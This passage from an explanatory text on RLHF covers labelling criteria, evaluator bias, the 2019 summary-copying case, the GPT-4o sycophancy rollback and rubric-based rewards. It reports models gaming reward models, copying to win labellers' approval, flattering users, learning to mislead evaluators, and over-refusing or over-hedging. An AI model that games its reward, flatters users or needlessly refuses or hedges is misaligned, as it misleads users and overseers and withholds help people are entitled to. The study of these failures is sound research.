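The researchers wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they really care about, which is why the evaluation prioritised them. Training the model towards them would have required design decisions that the researchers left to later work. One difficulty is that whether an output is harmful often depends on how it is used. Insults are harmful if they come from a customer-service chatbot, but useful to someone who needs examples to train a filter. The labellers saw the prompt but not the product behind it, so they often couldn't tell the two cases apart.

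If labellers put harmlessness first, they have to rank some refusals above answers that do what the user asked, and the model learns to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues worried that it might then refuse innocent requests too. They also thought the right amount of refusal differs between applications and should therefore be adjustable after training.

InstructGPT behaved much as its training priorities would suggest. When a prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when a prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. The researchers say that following harmful instructions is perhaps their models' greatest limitation. The labelling instructions may explain only part of this behaviour, since the researchers didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, and any model that gets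 better at following instructions will probably get better at following harmful ones.

### The evaluation's rule for trade-offs

OpenAI's evaluation instructions define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention, even if the user phrased the question badly. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless one doesn't hurt people or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Evaluators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher, but the more helpful output wins if it meets three conditions:

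- It is much more helpful than the other output.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

If two outputs are about equally helpful but have different faults, evaluators give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people the task affects. If they can't tell which is more likely to cause harm, they mark a tie. In borderline cases, they ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

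In an invented example, the prompt is "Write a two-line advertisement saying that my herbal tea cures colds." Answer A is a lively advertisement with a promise that the tea will cure a cold by morning. Answer B advertises the tea as a warm drink for a miserable day, with a note that it leaves out the claim about colds because tea doesn't cure them.

Under the training priorities, A ranks first because it does what the customer asked. Under the evaluation instructions, B ranks first because A meets the first condition but fails the other two: a false promise of a cure is seriously misleading, and health is a high-stakes subject. If the customer had only wanted to call the tea "the cosiest in the world", the exaggeration would mislead hardly anyone, and an advertisement that included the phrase would probably rank first under both sets of instructions.

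This affects what a low score means. Suppose that one model has learned the training priorities perfectly, while a rival always writes the answer that the evaluation favours. The two sets of instructions agree on 80% of prompts, where each model wins half the time, and conflict on the other 20%, where evaluators always prefer the rival. The first model's win rate is

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.40

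If the evaluators used the training instructions instead, it would be

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.60

The outputs are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the 40% might blame noisy labels or a failure of reinforcement learning, even though training had produced what the developer asked for. The developer can distinguish these explanations by having people judge the same outputs under both sets of instructions. If the model does well under the training instructions but badly under the evaluation instructions, it has learned the wrong priorities, whereas doing badly under both means it hasn't learned the priorities it was trained on.

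InstructGPT's scores were high despite the reversal. Labellers marked only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing sensitive content, so conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness were probably uncommon. The average score over all prompts can therefore be high even if the model does badly on the few where the priorities conflict. Scoring those prompts separately would show the problem.

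### The instruction to reward humility

OpenAI also told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting uncertainty. InstructGPT's answers sometimes expressed too much uncertainty. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. It then listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and what the pumpkin was made of, and only at the end suggested that the pumpkin might break.

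Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. Labellers may have tended to prefer outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. The researchers chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the fault. They didn't measure how often the model hedged or compare it with a model whose labellers had no such instruction.

The explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. But labellers don't necessarily favour caution without being told to. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, were too quick to see errors in cautious answers. An instruction to reward humility could correct that bias in some answers and overcorrect it in others.

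More precise instructions might help. OpenAI's evaluation instructions include the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" and state that an output should correct the false premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A more general instruction would be to reward answers whose confidence fits the evidence. This would penalise both needless hedging, as in the pumpkin answer, and confident guesses, but labellers would need to know the evidence to apply it.

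A developer could test the suspicion by giving the humility instruction to a random half of its labellers. Both groups would label the same pairs. The developer would then train a model on each group's labels and count how often each model hedged on questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions affect both the labels and the trained model.

### Broad criteria and separate rules

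Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but collected separate data for the two criteria. In one task, workers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to get the model to behave badly, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

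Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Chance would be about half right, so these models must have consistently preferred the wrong reply. For example, a detailed plan for a robbery is more helpful to the person who asked for it but also more harmful, so a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness will favour it.

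Training on a mixture of the two datasets solved much of the problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. With this design, the developer, rather than the labellers, decides how to weigh helpfulness against harm. It does this, perhaps without noticing, when it chooses how much of each dataset to use.

The instruction to pick the more harmful reply affected the conversations as well as the labels. Conversations about ordinary tasks tended to improve as they went on, while those meant to provoke harm got worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they think it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

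Google's DeepMind used narrower criteria for Sparrow, a chat model. Glaese and colleagues (2022), whose work Coyne discusses, asked labellers whether outputs broke particular rules, such as those against making threatening statements or offering financial advice. Labellers can answer such questions without weighing one kind of fault against another. The developer learns what was wrong with each output and can reword one rule without collecting every label again.

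Separate rules also have drawbacks. Labellers have to answer more questions about each output, and the developer still has to decide how much each rule should count. An output can also cause harm that no rule covers, or break a rule without causing harm. For example, advice to pay off a credit card before buying shares would break a rule against giving financial advice, but most people would find it sensible.

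During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI first asked labellers to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped this question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Labellers were instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. They can answer these from the text alone, but the answers measure harm only indirectly, since a horror story may be violent without hurting anyone.

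A narrow criterion can also favour a useless output. When OpenAI tested its models for toxicity, evaluators also rated how plausibly each output continued the text before it. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but its continuations were the least plausible and evaluators liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken responses.

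Broad criteria leave open whose standard labellers should apply. Coyne criticises OpenAI for asking whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether labellers should follow company policy, their own views or those of the community. He thinks such unclear instructions may partly explain why agreement is often low. A small change in wording can make the standard clear. Labellers asked "Which best fits company policy?" should apply the designers' standard, while those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" should apply the public's. A labeller who enjoys a joke but expects most people to find it offensive would answer yes to the second question.

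This criticism of OpenAI is somewhat harsh. The instructions go on to define each of the three words and give examples, and the question about the customer assistant is which output the labeller would rather receive. That gives labellers a standard for borderline cases, but the standard is their own preference, whereas the researchers described the project as aligning the model to the researchers' preferences.

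### Better guidance and better tools

Written criteria are of limited use if a labeller can't check an answer against them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Skywork, tested how much labels improve when labellers get extra help. The researchers started with a reward model trained on existing comparisons. The same labellers then labelled three more sets of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each. The researchers used each set to improve the reward model and measured its average score on public tests of how well it recognises the better output.

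| What the labellers had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with written guidance | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Guidance, a search engine and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Language models wrote the guidance separately for each comparison, covering the kind of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge that pair. People who checked 500 examples rated the lists of qualities 4.52 out of 5 and the advice on judging 4.03.

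In the last condition, labellers had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code to see whether it worked. They could ask AI models for help with other questions but had to make the final decision themselves.

The three sets contained different comparisons so that labellers couldn't rely on memory. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and found that the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain most of the 0.7-point improvement from adding guidance, but not the further 2.1 points from adding tools. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the rules for using them.

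The researchers also relabelled comparisons that people had already checked carefully. People without AI tools gave the original answer on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. When people worked with language models, the figures were 87% and 77%, so the help made more difference on objective comparisons, where there was a fact to check. However, the original labellers had also used AI tools, so the comparison favours methods like theirs.

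Detailed guidance can reduce differences of opinion as well as mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance made labels more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences. They also prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs that a labeller couldn't decide between. This approach suits questions of fact, such as whether code runs, but not surveys of opinion.

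### What labellers believe about the system

Labellers may also judge behaviour by how capable they think the system is, even if the instructions don't mention this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that makes mistakes should take the long one. A labeller who overestimates the car's ability may therefore train it to take a road it can't drive safely.

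The researchers first simulated this in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated labeller expected it to. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent did best when the labeller's expectation was accurate. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a labeller who expected no random moves.

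They then used videos from a driving simulator to test whether real people's beliefs affect their preferences. They randomly divided 259 participants into three groups. One group saw a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another saw a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

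Dandekar and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks and made the groups equal in size, which left 46 people in each. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person who saw the good driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving).

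The video may have changed how confident people felt, so dropping the less confident answers could distort the comparison. A crash might also make people more nervous about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. The researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Those who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's safety. This supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out general nervousness.

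Something similar could happen with language models, although this experiment doesn't test it. Suppose two versions of a coding assistant both update a database correctly, but one makes a backup first and the other skips it to finish sooner. A labeller who expects the assistant to make mistakes will probably prefer the version that makes a backup, while one who trusts the assistant may think the backup wastes time.

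Developers could improve labels by showing labellers what the system can do, but they could also use such demonstrations to get the labels they want. Dandekar and colleagues call it calibration when a developer shows a representative sample of the current system's behaviour, including its failures, and manipulation when the developer hides the failures to steer labellers' choices. They recommend telling labellers about known limitations and showing them new samples as training changes the system.

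The researchers chose the videos in the experiment to raise or lower people's confidence, so the videos don't meet this standard for calibration. The result shows that a video can change preferences. The researchers didn't train a car on the participants' choices, so they didn't test whether a representative video would produce a better system.

### When the criteria change

Ouyang and colleagues changed their labelling instructions during the project as they gave labellers feedback and better understood what they wanted to measure. They also corrected confusing or inconsistent instructions.

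Such changes are hard to avoid because labellers come across cases that nobody considered when writing the criteria. A labeller who has accepted "the cosiest tea in the world" as harmless exaggeration may later see "the healthiest tea in the world" and decide that it is a false claim. The labeller now has a clearer idea of truthfulness in advertising, but their earlier labels don't reflect it. Standards can also shift unintentionally, as when a mediocre output looks rather good after fifty terrible ones.

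Revising instructions can introduce new mistakes. OpenAI's published instructions for the toxicity test first give a plausibility scale of 0 to 2, but then define scores from 1 (a continuation that isn't at all plausible) to 7 (an excellent one). Further down, they give 2 as the score for a plausible output, which is probably left over from an earlier version. Two labellers with the same opinion of an output could reasonably have given it a 2 and a 6.

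Changing the questions makes results hard to compare. OpenAI's labellers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous" and 7.9% of the test prompts as "intent unclear", but OpenAI gives no figure for either label in the other set. If labellers understood the two phrases differently, the matching percentages are a coincidence.

Labels made under conflicting criteria may also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant features. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up such features, including the format of the text. They describe these findings as under-studied, but the findings are plausible. If half the labels reward truthfulness and half penalise it, for example, a reward model can't use truthfulness to predict the labels, so other features become relatively more useful.

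Developers can number each version of the instructions and store the number with every label. If a later version changes what counts as truthful, they can then find the labels that may need correcting. To see how much the change affects the labels, they can have people relabel a random sample of old comparisons under the new instructions. People don't always repeat their own judgements, so developers also need a baseline from a second sample relabelled under the old instructions.

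Suppose each sample contains 800 comparisons, and 18% of the labels change under the new instructions, compared with 10% under the old ones. The new wording then accounts for about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With only 200 comparisons in each sample, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the developer could hardly tell whether the new wording had a large effect or almost none.

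The developer should also look at which labels changed. If most of them concern advertisements, it can relabel the advertisements and keep the other labels. If the changes are spread across all kinds of prompt, it may have to relabel everything or train only on the newer labels.

Evaluators should judge all the models under the same version of the instructions. If the developer improves the instructions halfway through, evaluators need to judge the earlier outputs again. Otherwise, a newer model may seem better only because the evaluators have become more lenient. Their standards can also change while the wording stays the same. To detect this, a developer can mix a fixed set of old outputs into the work every few weeks and check whether their ratings rise.

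## What goes wrong when the same people train and evaluate a model?

When the people who train a model also evaluate it, their evaluation can't reveal mistakes in their own judgement. If they wrongly reward some feature during training, the model learns to produce it, and they reward it again when they evaluate the result. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 with a model that wrote summaries.

### Summaries that copied

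Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Each text came with a reference summary, either written by the Reddit poster or taken from the news site's highlights.

Labellers from Scale AI read each text with four summaries and picked the best summary. For each collection of texts, the researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 labels and then optimised GPT-2 for its score. Under the short instructions given to labellers, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text.

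Labellers from Scale also did the final evaluation, following the same instructions. Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, and a majority vote of three labellers decided the winner for each text.

| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labellers preferred the trained model to the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred the trained model to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
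| Labellers preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary | 97% | 89% |
| The trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |

Ziegler and colleagues found it worrying that labellers preferred their model's output to human writing 96% of the time, because the model was mostly copying. Labellers had an even stronger preference for a trivial program that copied the first three sentences.

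The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each collection and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. Another version, which first learned from the reference summaries, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying model to this version 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. The copying model's greater accuracy was a good reason for part of that preference.

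Ziegler and colleagues inferred from the results, without observing it directly, that some labellers mainly checked for copying because this is quick. This would explain, as accuracy does not, why labellers ranked copied sentences so far above summaries that people had written. Scale AI collected labels continuously during training, which made quality control difficult. By the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

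The researchers and the labellers often disagreed about which Reddit summary was best.

| Who judged the same four summaries | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, apparently by mistake.

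The labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. On another task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, they agreed with the researchers slightly more (44%) than with one another (38%), which looks more like random error. But the researchers labelled only a small sample, so both gaps could be due to chance. The sample also came from outputs the model produced before training, so the figures don't show how well people agreed about the copied summaries.

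Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with labellers from the same company that supplied its training labels. A high score shows that the model learned to match the labellers' judgement, but not that their judgement captures what the researchers care about. Counting the sentences the model copied exposed the problem because the count didn't depend on anyone's preferences.

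### How a bias passes the test

In an invented example, answer A has a true quality of 6 and answer B of 5, but B has a feature, such as a confident tone, that labellers overvalue by 1.5 points. They therefore score A at 6 and B at 6.5.

Suppose the reward model learns these scores exactly and the supervised model gives each answer half the time. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, ideal reinforcement learning would make the model give B about 99% of the time. The average quality of its answers would fall from 5.5 to about 5.0, while the labellers' average score would rise from 6.25 to about 6.5. If the same labellers evaluated the model, they would report an improvement.

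Whether new evaluators would notice the mistake depends on how strongly they share the bias. The last column below shows the win rate, calculated from the difference in scores using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Evaluators | Extra points for the feature | Score for A | Score for B | Win rate for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The training labellers | 1.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 62% |
| New people with nearly the same bias | 1.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 55% |
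| New people with a weaker bias | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 38% |
| People without the bias | 0 | 6 | 5 | 27% |

B is really one point worse, so any group that overvalues the feature by more than one point will prefer it. The people in the second row confirm the wrong result even though they took no part in training.

The fall from 62% to 55% is hard to interpret. With 400 independent comparisons per group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 7 points. New evaluators may also make more random mistakes, which pull any win rate towards 50%, but not past it. If a large sample gives 38%, the new evaluators are probably judging by a different standard, and the developer needs to find out which standard is better.

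Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, provide evidence that labellers' errors can lean in one direction. They removed the labellers with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether a text was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those labellers had erred equally in both directions, removing them should have changed the averages much less. The remaining labellers may still share a bias.

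Some new evaluators may miss the fault. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers gave short answers with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 955, compared with 963 for short correct answers. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means the correct answer would win only about 51% of comparisons. Experts were better at finding the errors, but they also favoured long answers more than crowdworkers did. Replacing crowdworkers with experts could therefore reveal more errors but increase the bias towards long answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on approval can also make errors harder for people to notice.

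### Bringing labellers closer to the researchers

OpenAI's next summarisation project kept the same people for training and evaluation, but tried to make them judge as the researchers did. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed the labelling in several ways:

- They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the work.
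- They paid labellers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.
- During paid training, labellers sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.
- Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This helped them notice ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post.
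- Researchers gave labellers regular feedback and discussed difficult comparisons with them in a chat room and on video calls.

On one set of comparisons in 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another (73%). Across the training data as a whole, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Labellers that year chose between two summaries, so they would have agreed with researchers half the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a score of about 0.46, compared with 0.17 for Reddit summaries in 2019. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 2020 figures leave out comparisons on which either person had no preference.

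The new models' results were also more believable. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from reference summaries. They preferred those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback about 65% of the time, after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

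Wholesale copying also seems to have stopped. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's pairs of neighbouring words that also appeared, in the same order, in the Reddit post. Training on feedback lowered this overlap from 48.9% to 46.0% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% in the smaller one. Better labelling may not be the main reason copying has fallen since 2019. The new models had first learned from reference summaries, and the 2019 version that did so also copied much less.

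The project also suggests that the 2019 labellers were less wrong about news than they had seemed. Like them, the new labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, rating them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7 on average. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements, including 20 in which a labeller had rated the first three sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable.

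The Reddit results differ from the news results. The 2019 labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference summary 97% of the time, but copying did poorly with the new labellers. The two projects filtered posts and limited length differently, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the Reddit result gives better evidence than the news result does that the 2019 labellers judged badly.

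### What the same labellers can catch

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model optimises harder for the reward model's score. They trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and had labellers compare the outputs with reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that labellers liked less.

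This was a useful result from an evaluation that reused labellers. A reward model only approximates their judgement, and they can tell when the approximation has failed. If the reward model overvalued the confident tone in the earlier example by 3 points and the labellers overvalued it by only 0.5, training would favour B, but the labellers would choose A and expose the error. If the labellers overvalued the tone by 1.5 points, they would choose B as well.

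Stiennon and colleagues define their goal as the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", so labellers who agree closely with them may also share their mistakes. The researchers consider this standard acceptable for summaries but not for tasks where people disagree about how the model should behave. For those tasks, they recommend hiring labellers from the groups the technology affects.

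### InstructGPT's held-out labellers

OpenAI's held-out labellers, who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data, preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply overfitting to the training labellers' preferences.

The researchers also tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose data they weren't trained on. They split the project's own labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once, with three training runs each time. The reward models predicted the left-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time (±0.9 points), compared with 72.4% (±0.4) for labellers in the training groups. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage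 over guessing when tested on new people.

Both results are good evidence against overfitting to individuals, but high accuracy on unseen labellers is compatible with a bias that all the labellers share. A reward model that learned a few labellers' unusual taste for bullet points would do worse on people without that taste. But if all the labellers overvalue a confident tone, a reward model that learns this will predict the left-out group's choices better.

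The people in the two tests also weren't very independent. The left-out groups in the second test belonged to the same screened team as the other labellers and could consult the same researchers. The held-out labellers who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 were more independent because they hadn't taken the screening test. Their verdict makes it less likely that the screening produced the result. But they came from the same vendors, so they may have had similar backgrounds and working habits.

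A shared bias is still an unlikely explanation for InstructGPT's whole lead over GPT-3. On the scale of the earlier example, the 85% win rate is a lead of about 1.7 points. GPT-3 could be the better model only if labellers overvalued some feature of InstructGPT's outputs by more than that. A win rate of 55% is a lead of only 0.2 points, which a small bias could produce. Independent evaluators are therefore most useful for comparing models that are close in quality.

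### Recent cases

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Before the release, OpenAI tried the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

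The users who tried the new model weren't necessarily the people whose ratings had trained it, but they came from the same population and also reacted to replies in their own conversations. Both groups were therefore likely to favour replies that agreed with them. The expert testers compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles but didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

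OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its other evaluations had also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem even with the same evaluators.

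*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on models. The researchers trained models in the same way, but varied the share of Arena data within a fixed training budget. On ArenaHard, a test made of Arena prompts, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. The researchers found no such gain more broadly, which shows how specific an improvement can be when training and test data have the same source. But the models also learned from the Arena data what kinds of question visitors ask, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of visitors' preferences.

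*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used different people for the training labels and for a small human evaluation. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which crowdworkers had labelled. Two of the researchers then compared 200 of the model's answers with reference answers. One preferred the model's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%. The figure from GPT-5-nano, a model judge, was 68.5%. With 200 examples, the margin of error on each figure is about 6 points.

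Neither researcher was likely to share the crowdworkers' habits, but both were evaluating their own method. Ziegler and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019. They regularly judged their own models' outputs, but felt uneasy about reporting the results and published only the accuracy counts. The 2025 evaluation was also meant to check the model judge, so it gives no win rate from the original crowdworkers to show whether reusing them would have made the model look better.

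### Why developers keep the same labellers

Training good labellers takes a lot of time. Ziegler and colleagues note that labellers also have to answer quality-control questions that don't become training data, and that some labels are wasted because they come from poor workers. In a short project, this extra work can take more human time than producing the labels researchers use. The extra work per task falls if the same good workers stay for several tasks. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their training set and a lot of their own time on quality control.

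Experienced labellers also know how to handle difficult cases. A newcomer might not know whether a summary that omits one important point is better than a complete one with a small error, while someone who has discussed fifty such cases with the researchers probably does. If the developer wants labellers to extend its own judgement, as Coyne puts it, replacing those who have learned that judgement with newcomers will make the evaluation less accurate.

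Keeping the same team also makes results easier to compare over time. If a developer changes the model and the evaluators together, it can't tell which caused a change in the win rate. A stable team's standards can still shift, so Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare a supervised model's summaries with the reference summaries in most batches. Their preference between the two stayed about the same throughout the project.

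These are good reasons to keep using experienced labellers, but they don't rule out using a second group for evaluation, which needs far fewer labels than training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about a tenth as many prompts for testing as for training the reward model, and a few hundred comparisons are often enough to detect a large difference between models. The main extra work is teaching the second group the task. This teaching can make the group less independent, because researchers who correct newcomers until they agree with the first group may pass on that group's biases.

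New evaluators can also repeat an old mistake if they follow the same instructions. Scale's instructions in 2019 contained nothing against copying, so labellers from another company could have followed them faithfully and still preferred the copied summaries.

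## What goes wrong when the same criteria are used for training and evaluation?

If new evaluators judge a model by the same criteria that guided its training, they can't reveal a gap in those criteria. For example, if a rubric (a written list of criteria that an answer meets or fails) omits factual accuracy, a model can score well in both training and evaluation while making false claims.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm 70 and I take warfarin for my heart. I've twisted my ankle. What can I take for the pain?" An invented rubric gives an answer one point for each of the following:

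- naming a painkiller that pharmacies sell without a prescription
- giving the usual dose
- recommending rest and ice
- explaining when to have the ankle examined
- using plain language

Warfarin reduces blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding, but the rubric has no criterion about this. Answer A recommends ibuprofen, gives the usual dose and meets the other three criteria, so it scores 5 out of 5. Answer B warns against ibuprofen and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol, but it gives no dose, so it scores 4.

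If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, its average score is 90%. With the share of points as the reward and a penalty weight β of 0.1, ideal reinforcement learning would make it give A about 88% of the time. Its average score would rise to 98%, and the share of answers with the warning would fall from 50% to 12%. A new panel of doctors who filled in the same rubric would confirm the 98%. Some of them would probably notice the danger, but the rubric has no place to record it.

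### How a list of criteria becomes a reward

A program can test whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI developers therefore pay professionals to write down what makes a piece of work good. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this industry for *You Could Be Next*, a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, and 科技迷M (2026) published a Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. On one project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, several hundred people wrote questions users might ask, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

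Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to train a model on such lists. They worked with Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used language models in place of experts to write most of the rubrics:

1. An OpenAI model reads a prompt and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
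2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. A model judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula turns these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

The formula is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.

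In one of the medical prompts, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard calculation gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

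Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly, recommends all 780 and doesn't mention the risk. It loses 1.0 for the dose, 0.7 for not explaining the partial correction and 0.9 for the pitfall, so its reward is 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51. A potentially harmful answer earns about half the marks even though the rubric covers the danger. If the model's other answers to the prompt score lower, training will make this one more likely.

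Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which produced the best results overall. This may let the judge deduct marks for a danger that isn't in the rubric, but it also gives the judge's own biases more influence.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematical reasoning that penalise faulty steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

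### Training and testing on doctors' criteria

In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, and a GPT-4 model judges whether answers meet them. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and trained models on about 3,500 of the others.

| What the model learned from | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
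|---|---:|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

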